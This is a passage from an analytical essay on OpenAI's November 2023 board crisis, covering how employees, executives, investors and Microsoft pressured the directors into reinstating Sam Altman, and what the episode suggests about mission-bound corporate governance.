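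The share sale was probably the most important reason why the staff's interests were closely aligned and urgent. An employee who might otherwise have waited a few weeks to see how OpenAI did under Shear risked losing the best chance to sell that she had ever had. But the hearts on Saturday, the anger at the board and the fear of collapse would all have existed without a tender offer. If OpenAI had a minimum holding period, the people who signed also included some who could sell little or nothing. Had the directors waited until the sale closed, they would probably still have faced a letter, but a less hurried one with fewer signatures. Employees would have had some cash, though most would have kept units whose price could still fall. By waiting, however, the directors would have risked losing their four-vote majority.

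The sale also mattered because employees could turn their units into cash only when investors agreed to buy them. Investors had no vote on the board's decisions, but they could withhold money from the employees the board depended on.

### Who was on the list

Employees who signed the demand for Altman's return preferred to be counted on his side that day, but they did not necessarily trust him. The signers included Sutskever, who had written 52 pages accusing Altman of lying, and Murati, who had supplied most of the screenshots. Because even the two main sources of the case against him signed, we can't tell how many of the other 743 also had doubts.

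We also can't tell from the number of signatures how many employees would have gone to Microsoft, because those ready to leave and those sure the board would give in signed the same letter. The unity did not last long. In May 2024, *OpenAI’s week of chaos has reopened a festering wound* (Goldman, 2024) described the company that had marched "in lockstep" six months earlier as a distant memory.

The directors had fired Altman partly because of what senior employees had told them, but three days later almost nobody at OpenAI was willing to side with them in public. That was an immediate problem for the directors, whatever the employees' motives were.

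## How did Altman's allies and OpenAI's executives turn the decision around?

Altman's supporters began working for his return on Friday, before the employee letter came on Monday. His friends outside OpenAI handled publicity and journalists. Investors lobbied the board, and some were ready to fund a new company if he wanted one. Inside OpenAI, several researchers quit at once, and the executives who stayed were soon trying to undo the decision they were supposed to carry out. The executives probably hurt the board most, because the directors needed them to run the company.

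### Advisers and publicity

Altman went home to San Francisco and gathered a team there. According to Farrow and Marantz, the team included Brian Chesky of Airbnb, the communications consultant Chris Lehane, former employees and lawyers. Altman's first post after the firing had sounded like a farewell ("i loved my time at openai"). Lehane encouraged him to engage on social media, while Chesky worked on the press.

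Lehane had a background in political campaigns, and Altman's team may have borrowed another technique from them. Farrow and Marantz report that Altman told Murati, then interim chief executive, that his team was doing opposition research on her and others behind his removal. In politics, the term means collecting damaging information about a rival. Altman said he did not remember telling her this, which is not quite a denial, but the claim still rests on the magazine's sources. If he did say it, Murati had more reason than most to worry, because she had supplied most of the screenshots for Sutskever's memo and her team did not know she had.

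The advisers could make Altman's return look likely, though they had no vote at OpenAI and could not offer its staff jobs. That mattered to employees deciding whether to support him and to anyone the board might ask to replace him. Nat Friedman, the former head of GitHub, and Alex Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI, reportedly turned down approaches from the board. Their reasons are not public, but anyone considering the job on Sunday could see that Altman was at OpenAI's offices trying to get it back.

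### What the investors did

The Information reported that Tiger Global and Sequoia were trying to get Altman reinstated, and Bloomberg News reported the same of Thrive Capital and Microsoft. Vinod Khosla, whose firm had invested in OpenAI early, wanted Altman back but was also willing to back him in a new venture. Thrive had the most immediate leverage, because it had not yet paid for the employees' units.

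Investors also drew up a list of possible directors, which reportedly included Bret Taylor. He became chair of the new board that week, while none of Microsoft's suggestions got a seat at the time, so the investors may have had more influence than Microsoft over who replaced the old board. But the employees and Altman also proposed Taylor, who, as a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, would have been on many people's lists. The Wall Street Journal reported that Chesky was another candidate. Had Chesky joined the board, he would have been supervising Altman after helping to run Altman's campaign.

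Scientific American's opinion article *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* concluded that OpenAI was now "controlled by venture capitalists and a multitrillion-dollar public tech company". On this view, Altman was subordinate to the financial interests that had reinstated him. The order of events suggests the investors had less power than that. They had been lobbying since Saturday, but the board still appointed Emmett Shear on Sunday night. Altman returned only after the staff had threatened to leave.

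### The first resignations

The directors had meant to keep Brockman at the company, but he resigned the same day. Pachocki, the head of research, and the researchers Aleksander Mądry and Szymon Sidor also resigned that day.

Two of these men had apparent reasons to sympathize with the board. Mądry had recently begun leading OpenAI's team on catastrophic risks from AI. Sutskever wrote in his memo that Altman had misled Pachocki, but Pachocki still quit in support of Altman. He may not have known about the memo, or he may have seen the incident differently from Sutskever.

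These resignations are better evidence of loyalty than the signatures on Monday's letter, because the researchers left before Microsoft had offered anyone a job and risked losing their unearned units and their place in the share sale. But some of that loyalty may have been to Brockman, with whom Pachocki had worked closely. The directors gave employees two reasons to leave by removing both men at once.

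When the board named Shear on Sunday night, dozens more employees announced they were quitting, according to The Information. Few of these resignations probably took effect, because Altman was back two days later.

### Murati changes sides

By Sunday, Murati, a main source of the case against Altman, was using her position as interim chief executive to try to bring him and Brockman back.

An interim chief executive like Murati could normally hire people, but only the board could make Altman chief executive again. It is unclear what post she planned to give him. Bloomberg News reported that she, Jason Kwon and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, were also pressing for a new board. The directors still had formal authority over her job, and they replaced her with Shear.

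Trial exhibits include 78 texts that Murati and Altman exchanged over 14 hours, from early Sunday evening to Monday morning. According to Field, Altman wrote that D'Angelo was trying to get the board to agree to a "configuration". Altman and Nadella had told D'Angelo that it didn't work and that they needed to start preparing "plan b".

Later, while Murati was dealing with the directors, Altman asked her whether things were going "directionally good or bad", adding that Nadella and others were anxious. She answered, "Directionally very bad. Sam this is very bad." He asked to join the meeting, but she told him the board did not want him there. He said he was still willing to walk away if that would help, and wondered whether the directors were preparing "crazy lawsuits" against him. Murati replied that the directors had taken her through "all the reasons" he could not be chief executive. They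 wanted to put someone new in place that night, a person she called a "rando twitch guy". She hoped Nadella could "help undo this".

The directors had kept their plans from Altman until they fired him. Two days later, their interim chief executive was telling him about their deliberations almost as they happened. Altman wanted this information partly for Microsoft.

The texts also show that the directors had explained their reasons to Murati at some length by Sunday night, although she complained that the board had not justified itself. She may have found the reasons inadequate, and she had supplied some of them herself.

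Altman also asked Murati whether it was time to send the board the employees' letter. She told him it "wouldn't matter", because the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and simply didn't want his "hand on agi". So Altman knew about the letter and was discussing its timing with Murati before the board received it. Hundreds of people still chose to sign, but the letter was not a wholly independent staff revolt. Murati was the first to sign it, and on Monday morning she called it "our petition" in a text to Kevin Scott at Microsoft.

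She has said she acted to save the company. "OpenAI was at catastrophic risk of falling apart," she testified, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. In June 2026 she told a Bloomberg conference in San Francisco that OpenAI would probably have disintegrated if she had not acted quickly. She added that she had known what she needed to do at each point, however chaotic things looked. The conference remarks are from 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's report.

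Toner saw much less purpose in Murati's conduct after the firing. She called Murati "strikingly unsupportive" and "remarkably passive", and said Murati had been "waiting to see which way the wind would blow".

Murati may have been "passive" on Friday, but on Sunday she was working hard for Altman's side. Her own account is also consistent with her complaints about how Altman managed. She could have believed them all and still thought that firing him was the wrong remedy.

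Her account does not explain why she let the staff keep believing that the board had no grounds for its decision. She was the first to sign the letter, which listed her own replacement among its grievances, although by Toner's account she had been reluctant to serve. Telling her team what she had told the directors might have calmed some employees, but it would also have put her own position at risk. Protecting the company and protecting herself were both good reasons to keep quiet, so her silence doesn't show which mattered more to her.

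Changing sides did not fully repair Mira Murati's standing. Fortune (2024) reported that she still faced "lingering resentment" over her part in the firing. She left OpenAI in 2024 and founded another AI company, Thinking Machines Lab.

### Sutskever changes sides

Sutskever had expected little reaction from the staff, but Pachocki, his head of research, quit within hours of the firing. Then the executives told the directors in a meeting that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return.

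That weekend he also learned that he and the other directors disagreed about what should happen next. He was on a call with Anthropic's leaders, Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, about a merger. He said in his deposition that the proposal would have put Anthropic in charge of OpenAI. He was "very unhappy" about this, while the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. He did not know which side had made the first approach, and this account relies on his memory of a brief discussion two years earlier. If he remembered correctly, the other directors were willing to consider giving up OpenAI's independence, whereas he had voted for OpenAI to continue without Altman.

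On Monday Sutskever signed the employee letter and posted that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. "I felt that, had I not done this, the company would be destroyed," he said at the trial (Hemmadi, 2026). According to Observer, he called the reversal a "Hail Mary", meaning a desperate last attempt. He also testified that he had felt "a great deal of ownership of OpenAI" and had put his life into it (AI News, 2026).

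When Sutskever apologized in 2023, he was mainly sorry about what the firing had done to the company, and he did not say he had been wrong about Altman. When a lawyer asked him in 2025 about the memo's accusation over GPT-4 Turbo, he said he had learned no facts since that changed his view. But employees could easily misread his apology as an admission that the case against Altman was baseless.

The sequence of events supports Sutskever's explanation. According to Hemmadi, he changed his mind after Microsoft's offer and the staff's threat to leave, when OpenAI might really have collapsed. A collapse would also have wiped out the value of his equity, though he said this did not concern him. If he hoped to regain his old position, he failed. He got no seat on the new board and left in 2024 to start another company, Safe Superintelligence. A lawyer for OpenAI said at the trial that Sutskever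 had been estranged from Altman and Brockman ever since.

After Ilya Sutskever changed sides, the three independent directors could still outvote him. Under the 2016 bylaws, they could even have removed him from the board, though there is no sign that they tried.

When Sutskever signed the employees' letter, the independent directors lost their only colleague on the board who still worked at OpenAI. He had defended the firing to the staff on Friday, and he could speak from experience about Altman as a manager. Without him, only three outsiders, whom many employees hardly knew, were left to defend the decision. Murati saw at once how useful his signature was. Early on Monday she texted Scott that they were "close to having the board resign". "For real this time?" he asked. "It seems so," she wrote, and told him that Sutskever had signed.

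### What the staff heard

In The Mendocino Voice's account of her testimony, McCauley had heard that Altman and Brockman were making the "evil coup" calls to employees, but she did not claim to have heard one herself. The idea could also spread without Altman. At the staff meeting two hours after the firing, Sutskever already had to deny that it was a hostile takeover.

The directors relied on OpenAI's executives to talk to the staff, but the executives wanted Altman back. Lightcap wrote the memo telling employees that there had been no "malfeasance". Kwon told them he was optimistic about bringing back Altman, Brockman and the others who had left. Toner announced Shear's appointment herself on Slack, the company's internal chat system, but by then employees had spent more than two days listening mostly to people who opposed the firing.

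The directors also made their position look weaker than it was. The Verge reported on Saturday that they had agreed in principle to resign and let Altman return, then missed a deadline to do so. Altman's texts partly support the story, because he asked Murati why the board had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back". Employees who heard the story could reasonably conclude that the directors no longer believed in their decision and that supporting them would be pointless.

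Fortune reported that Toner, one of the directors, said an OpenAI lawyer had privately told her that the firing might bring the company down, and that she would breach her fiduciary duties if she did not resign immediately. The argument was weak, because her duties were to the nonprofit and its mission. But a threat of personal legal trouble can frighten a director even if a court would probably reject the claim.

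Platformer's *We finally know why Sam Altman was fired from OpenAI* asked whether it would have mattered if people had known the board's reasons at the time. The facts alone would not have kept every employee on the board's side, since Murati and Sutskever knew as much of the case as anyone and both signed the letter. But they changed course because they thought the company was about to collapse, and it looked that way largely because hundreds of colleagues who knew nothing of the case had turned against the board. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Keach Hagey's account, also describes directors who came to distrust Altman but failed to persuade the executives and employees. A detailed statement on Friday afternoon would probably have won over only some of the staff, but even that would have made the threat to leave much weaker.

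### How much of this was Altman?

Any board that suddenly fired a successful founder would have met some of this resistance. Investors would have tried to protect their money, and employees waiting to sell shares would have been alarmed. A partner as dependent on the company as Microsoft would have looked for a way to keep the team together.

Being a famous founder does not guarantee a quick return, though. The day after the firing, Fortune (2023) compared Altman with Steve Jobs, who left Apple in 1985 and did not come back for more than a decade. Jobs was at least as closely identified with Apple as Altman was with OpenAI, but Apple's chief executive was John Sculley, and most of the other executives stayed with him when Jobs left to found a new company. OpenAI's board had no equivalent to Sculley. Murati, its interim chief executive, was texting Altman from the board's side of the negotiations.

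Altman was unusually well connected, even for Silicon Valley. He knew many founders and investors from running Y Combinator, and he dealt directly with Nadella. By Saturday night, he had a publicity team, several investors and Microsoft working on his behalf, which another chief executive might not have managed so quickly. This support probably explains much of why he was back within five days.

Altman's popularity explains much less about why Murati and Sutskever helped to restore him. Both had accused him of dishonesty, and both repeated the accusation under oath years later, but they helped him return because they thought OpenAI would not survive otherwise. A founder with few friends could have received the same help if enough of the company's best researchers had been ready to leave with him.

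## Why did the board give way, and could it have held out?

By Monday 20 November the staff, the executives and several investors wanted the directors gone, but none of these groups could remove them. The three independent directors still had a majority without Sutskever and could have kept refusing to resign. They gave way because they came to think their other choices were worse.

The board could have stood by Emmett Shear as chief executive, merged with Anthropic, or let the company shrink or fail. The directors tried the first, discussed the second, and alarmed nearly everyone by refusing to rule out the third, but they eventually bargained with Altman.

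### Keeping Emmett Shear

The directors had fired Altman without lining up a permanent successor. By the end of the weekend, Nat Friedman and Alex Wang had reportedly turned the job down. Shear, who had left Twitch in March and had been avoiding full-time work, wrote in a public post that he got the call on Sunday and accepted after thinking about it for "just a few hours". Axios' *OpenAI board names a new interim CEO* (2023), which reprinted the post, reported that Sutskever told the staff about Shear's appointment on Sunday night. By early Monday, Sutskever had signed the letter telling the board to resign.

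The directors apparently did not plan to stop selling OpenAI's products, though employees feared they would. Shear wrote that he was "not crazy enough to take this job without board support for commercializing" OpenAI's models. He also said that he had checked the board's reasons before accepting, and that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. Shear had called for a slowdown in advanced AI, and on a podcast four months earlier he had put the chance of an AI catastrophe at between 5 and 50 percent. Those views made him look like a natural choice for directors who worried about AGI, and Gizmodo's *Former OpenAI CEO* assumed the board had chosen him for them.

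In the same post, though, written at one in the morning on Monday, Shear said that the board had handled Altman's removal "very badly" and that this had seriously damaged trust. In his first 30 days, he planned to talk to employees, partners, investors and customers, rebuild the leadership team, and hire an independent investigator to write a full report. If what he learned called for it, he would push for "significant governance changes". The plan was sensible, but the company did not have a month to spare. Hundreds of employees signed the letter that same night, and according to Gizmodo, staff greeted his appointment on Slack with an obscene emoji.

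Then Shear himself reportedly threatened to leave unless the directors showed him evidence against Altman (Horetski, *Emmett Shear threatening to leave OpenAI if board can’t prove Sam Altman’s wrongdoing*). His own post contradicts Gizmodo's inference that he had taken the job without knowing why it was vacant. Most likely the directors had told him their reasons and he now wanted proof, without which he could hardly ask employees to stay.

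The board could in principle have kept Shear. *OpenAI’s new CEO once labeled himself ‘super opinionated’* (Chloe Taylor, 2023) reported that Nadella was willing to work with Shear's team while leaving open the chance that Altman would return. OpenAI would therefore still have had its computers and its largest customer, but it lacked a staff willing to work for Shear. If he had quit as well, the directors would have needed a fourth chief executive in under a week, and any candidate would have known how the last two had fared.

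By Tuesday Shear was helping to arrange Altman's return. Gizmodo put his time in charge at 55 hours and 32 minutes. Afterwards he said the outcome had "maximized safety alongside doing right by all stakeholders involved". His opinion deserves some weight because he took the risk of catastrophe from AI seriously and had heard the directors' side, but he also had an obvious reason to describe his time in charge as a success.

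### Merging with Anthropic

OpenAI was about to lose people who knew how to build and run very large models. Anthropic had such people, many of whom had done this work at OpenAI before they left. According to Drew's *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*, the proposal that Sutskever described in his deposition might have made Dario Amodei chief executive of both companies.

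Sutskever remembered two calls. On the first, Toner told the other directors about the proposal. On the second, Anthropic's leaders said they were excited about it but described practical obstacles that stopped it from going further. He did not know what the obstacles were. Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI’s Bombshell Deposition* guesses that they involved the two companies' agreements with their investors. This is a good guess, since Microsoft could veto any merger involving the capped-profit company, and Amazon and Google, its main competitors in cloud computing, had both invested in Anthropic.

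News reports from November 2023 gave a simpler account, in which the board approached Amodei and he refused to negotiate. The two versions are similar, since someone declining politely may well cite practical obstacles. They differ mainly on whether Anthropic was ever interested.

It is also unclear who started the talks. Marketing AI Institute wrote that Sutskever had identified Toner as the one who suggested the merger, but he testified that he did not know which side had approached the other first. After the transcript came out, Toner denied arranging the call and disputed Sutskever's recollection that the other directors had supported a merger.

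Sutskever and Toner, both directors that weekend, disagree about whether their colleagues on the board supported the idea. Toner had reason to play it down, because many OpenAI employees would have seen it as handing their company to a competitor. Sutskever hated the idea, so he may have mistaken a willingness to listen for support. He conceded that he could not definitely remember anyone arguing for it.

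The directors could not have merged OpenAI with Anthropic by themselves. Microsoft had no reason to consent, and the employees were free to leave. People who objected to Shear as an outsider would probably have objected at least as strongly to being run by a rival. Anthropic might have ended up with OpenAI's models and customers but few of its researchers.

### Letting the company fail

At a meeting during the crisis, the executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. Toner disagreed, saying that destruction "could be" consistent with the mission, according to the New York Times account cited by Fried and Reiter. The employees wrote "would be" in their letter, which CryptoSlate quotes. Sutskever thought she had put it "even more directly than that".

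If Toner said "could", she was stating a principle that is hard to dispute, but if she said "would", she was telling the executives that the directors might accept the loss of OpenAI that week.

The best argument for her answer is that if directors must save the company no matter what, anyone who can wreck it can overrule them. Employees could block any decision they disliked by threatening to leave, and the board would control only matters nobody cared about. OpenAI had accepted in its Charter that it might one day have to stop competing.

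Her answer was also partly about Altman. A thriving company whose chief executive misleads the people overseeing him could do more harm with AGI than no company at all. Piedmont Exedra reported that McCauley testified the board had been hearing about a "toxic culture" in which others were "copying" Altman's dishonesty. If she was right, the dishonesty had already spread beyond Altman, and the directors could not count on the organisation to behave well without supervision.

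None of this shows that the board should have let OpenAI fail in November 2023, because the directors had accused Altman of withholding and misstating information, not of building anything too dangerous to exist.

Microsoft's job offer weakened her case further, because a collapse would then have moved the research to Microsoft without slowing it much.

Toner may not have known about the offer when she spoke. The employees quoted her in the letter that became public on Monday morning, so she must have spoken before then, quite possibly before Nadella's announcement late on Sunday. Her answer was much easier to defend on Friday or Saturday, when a collapse might still have scattered OpenAI's researchers across the industry and slowed everyone down for a while.

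In either case, it was a mistake to say nothing more. The executives had asked, in effect, what the directors would do if the staff left. A better reply would have been that the company would survive, with a plan for how. The directors seem to have had no such plan, and the sentence that reached the employees made the board sound indifferent to everyone's work.

The company might also have shrunk without failing. OpenAI would still have had GPT-4, ChatGPT, its paying customers, the 25 or so people who did not sign the letter, and any signers who decided not to resign. Shear could have hired more. A smaller OpenAI might have kept selling its existing models and studying their safety, but stopped competing to build bigger ones. Some people who worry about AGI would have welcomed that. But Microsoft had the right to sell the same models, and customers would have had little reason to stay with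 OpenAI once its best researchers had moved to Microsoft. This is conjecture, since nobody outside the company knows how much cash it had or how many signers would have left.

### The settlement

So the directors bargained. They had leverage because only they could elect a new board, and Altman needed their signatures to get his job back. If they had resigned without electing replacements, nobody except perhaps Sutskever would have had the right to choose the charity's directors.

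Under the agreement of 21 November, Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined, with Taylor as chair. Altman returned as chief executive and Brockman returned to the company, but neither regained his board seat. Altman also agreed to an investigation. On 29 November OpenAI confirmed that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer at board meetings. An observer could not have prevented the firing on 17 November, but would have given Nadella more warning than the few minutes he got.

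The directors did not concede everything that Altman and the employees had demanded. VentureBeat reported that Altman's terms over the weekend required the board to resign and clear him of wrongdoing. The employees also wanted every director out. The old board kept one of its members in place, refused to exonerate Altman, and kept both him and Brockman off the new board.

Altman may have given up his board seat late in the negotiations. Earlier on Tuesday he was expecting a board of five, according to GeekWire, and Nadella asked him whether it would be Summers, someone else "and you three", which suggests Nadella thought Altman would be on it. By the end of the day Altman had agreed to a board of three that did not include him.

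The directors had much less say over what happened next. They had gone from holding all four votes to holding one of three, and Fortune described the two newcomers, Taylor and Summers, as more friendly to investors. The two also ran the investigation. Shear had promised an investigator who would write a full report, but the lawyers who conducted it delivered their findings orally. They found that Altman's conduct had not required his removal, and he rejoined the board on 8 March 2024, less than four months after leaving it.

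D'Angelo was still on the nonprofit's board in May 2026, according to GeekWire. Altman was also a member, but Brockman was not. Summers had resigned in November 2025, after his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein was published.

Tuesday was probably close to the best time the directors had left to make a deal. They might have held out a few more days for better terms, such as a written report or a second director staying, but their bargaining position depended on there being a company for Altman to return to. Once large numbers of employees had started work at Microsoft, he would have had little reason to care who sat on OpenAI's board.

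### What changed between Sunday and Tuesday

The directors opened talks with Altman on Saturday, rejected his terms on Sunday and accepted his return on Tuesday. The pressure on them grew over those days.

| Decision | Pressures by then |
|---|---|
| Saturday: the board talks to Altman about returning | Brockman and several researchers have resigned. Executives and investors are objecting. The board has given no examples of what Altman did. |
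| Sunday night: the board rejects his terms and appoints Shear | Many employees have posted their support for Altman. The share sale is in doubt. Microsoft has plans for a subsidiary but has not announced them. |
| Tuesday night: the board agrees to his return | Microsoft has publicly offered jobs. About 745 employees have signed the letter. Sutskever has changed sides, and Shear has reportedly threatened to quit. |

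The directors already faced pressure from Altman's friends, the threatened share sale and the board's own silence on Sunday night, when they refused to bring him back. Those three pressures cannot by themselves explain why they gave in two days later. The new pressures on Monday were Microsoft's public offer and the reaction to Shear, including the letter and Sutskever's signature on it.

The timing shows what finally made the board give way, but an older pressure could still have been essential, because the letter might have attracted far fewer signatures without it.

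In an interview on his return, reposted in WBU's *Sam Altman seems to admit the existence of “new secret AI project”*, Altman said the board had asked him back the day after firing him, and that he had at first felt defiant, hurt and angry. Only his side of that conversation is public, though his private texts to Murati that weekend agree with it. If he was right, the directors had begun to doubt their decision within a day, and much of the fight after that was over whether they would have to resign and clear his name, rather than whether he could come back.

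### Without Microsoft's offer

There is a strong case that Microsoft decided the outcome. The directors refused to reinstate Altman on Sunday evening, Nadella made his offer just before midnight, and by Tuesday they had agreed to Altman's return. Toner testified that the offer changed their thinking, and the CMA thought Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's active support. On Sunday night Murati was still telling Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits", but they may well have cared more once everyone was going to leave for Microsoft.

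But many employees were ready to leave before Microsoft offered them anything. Kevin Scott emailed colleagues at Microsoft that a "whole horde" of OpenAI staff had told Altman and Brockman they would resign. GeekWire quotes the email, which appears to be the one that Internal Tech Emails dates to Sunday at 7:31 a.m., more than half a day before Nadella's post. According to California Insider, Nadella said in court that he had offered the jobs because people were already planning to leave. He had an interest in giving that explanation, but Scott wrote his email long before the lawsuit.

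Without the offer, those people would have gone in different directions. Engadget's *Sam Altman will not be returning to OpenAI* mentioned a new start-up under Altman and rivals such as Google as possible destinations. Murati was still worried about this on Monday morning, after the offer was public. She asked Nadella for a statement that would bring the team together, because it was important not to "lose researchers to Demis or Elon" (Field quotes the text). She meant Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Musk.

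Scattered departures would still have hurt OpenAI badly, but fewer people would have left, and more slowly, giving Shear time to persuade them individually to stay. So if Microsoft had stayed out, the firing would have had perhaps an even chance of lasting. A higher estimate is hard to justify because the directors were already discussing Altman's return on Saturday. They might have taken him back on terms better for the board, with more of the old directors still in place to watch him.

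### Without the share sale, or without Altman's friends

The best argument that the share sale was decisive is that it gave employees with different opinions of Altman the same urgent reason to want him back.

The order of events counts against this. Employees could read on Saturday that the sale was in jeopardy, but by Sunday evening only a few had resigned. They signed the letter in large numbers after the board appointed Shear and Microsoft offered them jobs. Had the sale closed a month earlier, the directors would still have faced Microsoft, the executives and several hundred angry people. Altman would probably have returned anyway, though perhaps a week or two later. The delay would have depended on how many employees cared mainly about the money, which nobody knows.

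Altman's network seems to have mattered more at the start of the crisis than at the end. At 4:18 p.m. Pacific time on Saturday, Fortune (2023) reported that Altman could be close to reinstatement because of a campaign by angry investors. About four hours later, Brad Smith sent a message that Microsoft's papers were ready. Without well-connected friends and investors, Altman might have spent that weekend looking for a lawyer, and the directors might have used it to explain themselves and find a successor. The Microsoft offer also grew out of Altman's relationship with Nadella, who was texting him before eight on Saturday morning and might have taken days to text a chief executive he hardly knew.

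Accounts differ on how much of this was Altman's own doing. He has said he was going to accept the firing until other people fought back on his behalf. In *OpenAI #16*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, says the New Yorker investigation gives a different account, in which Altman flew home on the day of the firing and set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile". If Altman is right, his supporters would have mobilised even without his involvement.

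Altman's friends could not get him reinstated on their own, as the board's refusal on Sunday night showed. If he had been less sociable but his staff just as loyal, the talks would probably have started later and ended much the same way. That assumes Microsoft would have acted just as quickly to protect its investment, which seems likely but can't be checked.

### If the directors had explained themselves

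The directors created only one of the pressures on them, by not explaining why they had fired Altman, and nearly everyone they dealt with asked for an explanation. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* reports that the executives gave them 30 minutes to explain the firing or resign, and said they would leave otherwise. The employees complained in their letter that the board had produced no evidence, and Shear wanted evidence too. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reports that Nadella told the court he "never got clarity" about the lack of candor.

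The executives' ultimatum is the best evidence that the board lost because it did not explain the firing, since the executives were offering the directors a way to stay. An explanation that satisfied even half of them would have given Shear, or Murati before him, a management team to work with. It would also have changed how employees saw the Microsoft offer. Those who believed that Altman had misled the board about safety reviews might still have followed him, but each would have had to decide whether they wanted to.

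Sutskever told the jury that the board had accepted "legal advice that wasn't very good", WIRED reported. He may have meant the advice to keep the announcement vague. If so, the advice protected the directors against a lawsuit that Altman never brought, but lost them the staff support they needed.

But an explanation might not have been enough, since Murati and Sutskever knew the reasons and still ended up wanting Altman back. The board would also have had to give it early. On Friday afternoon it would have been news, but by Monday, with 500 names on the letter, many employees would have taken it for an excuse. Some would have read about the GPT-4 approvals and not cared.

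A full statement of the board's reasons on Friday probably would not have made the firing last once Microsoft made its offer, though it might have won the directors better terms. This is a guess, since nobody wrote such a statement and we can't know how several hundred people would have reacted to it. The firing would have been much more likely to last if the board had explained it well and Microsoft had made no offer. In that case, Altman would most likely have founded a company and taken a few dozen researchers with him. OpenAI had already had a similar departure when Dario Amodei and his colleagues left to start Anthropic, and it had gone on to release ChatGPT.

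## Is a mission-bound board always likely to lose to a chief executive?

In 2024 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Altman whether he trusted himself with the power that building AGI first would bring. Altman said that no one person should have total control over AGI and that he wanted "a robust governance system". He conceded that the old board could legally dismiss him but that "in practice it didn't quite work", and called this "its own kind of governance failure". Luciano-Adams (2026) reports in *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, played the clip in court in May 2026. When OpenAI's lawyer questioned him afterwards, Altman pointed out that the old board had technically fired him, rehired him and appointed its successors.

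Both of his statements are correct. The directors used their formal authority at every step, including the steps that undid their decision. Lawyers and scholars have since disagreed about what failed. Some blame the structure or the directors, while others think the board had too much power to begin with, or that it was right but outmatched.

### Control without ownership

Within weeks of the crisis, Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita argued in Harvard Business Review that AI companies need so much cash that even creative governance structures will struggle to restrain the profit motive (*AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance*, 2023). He thought good corporate governance could help for a while. But if AI became uncontrollable, it would be too late for a safety-minded board to "pull the plug", and only governments could regulate a risk of that size, according to Board Agenda's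 *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023).

A longer version of the argument, *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (Harvard Law Review, 2025), starts from a theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales about why public companies lose their social commitments. Suppose a bidder offers shareholders a high price for a clean company because it plans to raise profits by polluting. A shareholder may dislike pollution, but her few shares will not decide the outcome, so she might as well take the money. If enough shareholders reason this way, the bidder wins. Directors who want to keep control anticipate this and pollute first, which raises the share price and keeps bidders away. Hart and Zingales call this *amoral drift*. Their remedies shift power from shareholders to a protected board or a controlling owner.

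OpenAI's board lost even though the company had protected it from shareholders. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that the board was still exposed to the employees and suppliers it calls "superstakeholders". OpenAI could not afford to pay its researchers and Microsoft entirely in cash, so it gave them claims on future profits. They then wanted profit as much as any shareholder would, and they could also bring the company to a halt. An unhappy shareholder can only sell, but researchers who leave take their skills with them, and Altman had once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would effectively stop if Microsoft cut off its servers.

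On this view, how a company pays its staff affects who controls it. An employee who earns only a salary tends to prefer a stable company, because she gains little if a risky plan succeeds and may lose her job if it fails. A share of the profits gives an employee more reason to take risks. OpenAI's researchers also had little to fear from layoffs, since other companies wanted to hire them.

A company could try to change those incentives. It might give employees more shares when it meets safety targets, but safety is hard to measure, and shares earned over three years cannot reflect harm that appears decades later. It could also pay staff in cash raised from bonds that it would not have to repay if it met its social goals, but finding enough investors to buy them would be difficult.

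The theory explains why taking votes away from investors did not protect the board, but it explains the events of that week less well. The article's account of the crisis is explicitly speculative. "Drift" suggests a gradual loss of principle, but the fight lasted five days, and Sutskever and Murati changed sides because they thought the company was about to collapse.

Paying employees entirely in cash would not have solved the board's problem, because they could still have accepted Microsoft's job offer. Their profit units gave them a strong reason to object to the firing, but their threat to leave worked because they could all go to the same place.

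### A sound structure used badly

Corporate lawyers tended to focus on the directors' conduct. Before the WilmerHale investigation had finished, the law firm Foley & Lardner wrote that its lawyers often remind themselves "not to confuse legal control with actual power". OpenAI's board had legal control, but Altman had actual power because staff, investors and friends in Silicon Valley supported him.

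Foley & Lardner advised directors to work out, before firing a chief executive, how employees and investors will respond, and then how everyone else will respond to that. Even experienced directors go through only a few dozen crises or major deals in a career, while outside lawyers, bankers and publicists may see dozens in a year. The firm sells this kind of advice, but the advice is still sensible. In the same 2024 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, Altman similarly complained that the old board had not had many experienced board members.

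Foley & Lardner also thought the board should have included someone who could speak for the company's investors and other economic interests. The firm doubted that the law let directors consider only humanity's interests and disregard those of investors and employees. Fried and Reiter disagree. They are somewhat cautious because the for-profit company's operating agreement was not publicly filed, but as far as they can tell, the directors' only obligation was to the nonprofit's mission. OpenAI's warning to investors that the mission came before profit supports their reading. Still, a director who knew the investors well might have guessed what Nadella would do over the weekend.

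The directors made mistakes, including a vague announcement and the lack of a permanent successor. But even Foley & Lardner said it would be "too easy" to claim that a different board would have avoided the mess. Some of the mistakes also followed from who sat on the board. Altman and Brockman were directors, so the other four could not investigate openly. A board without executives could have hired investigators in the ordinary way and tested Sutskever's memo before acting on it. The directors' secrecy was partly bad judgment, but putting a chief executive on the board that supervises him also encourages secrecy.

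### A board that answered to nobody

Fried and Reiter worry that mission-bound directors may do too much, whereas the usual worry is that they will do too little because they need money and will give in to the people who supply it. Nobody can vote such directors out, and because there is no agreed measure of whether AI has benefited humanity, nobody can reward them for success either. They may therefore hurt both investors and their own mission, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

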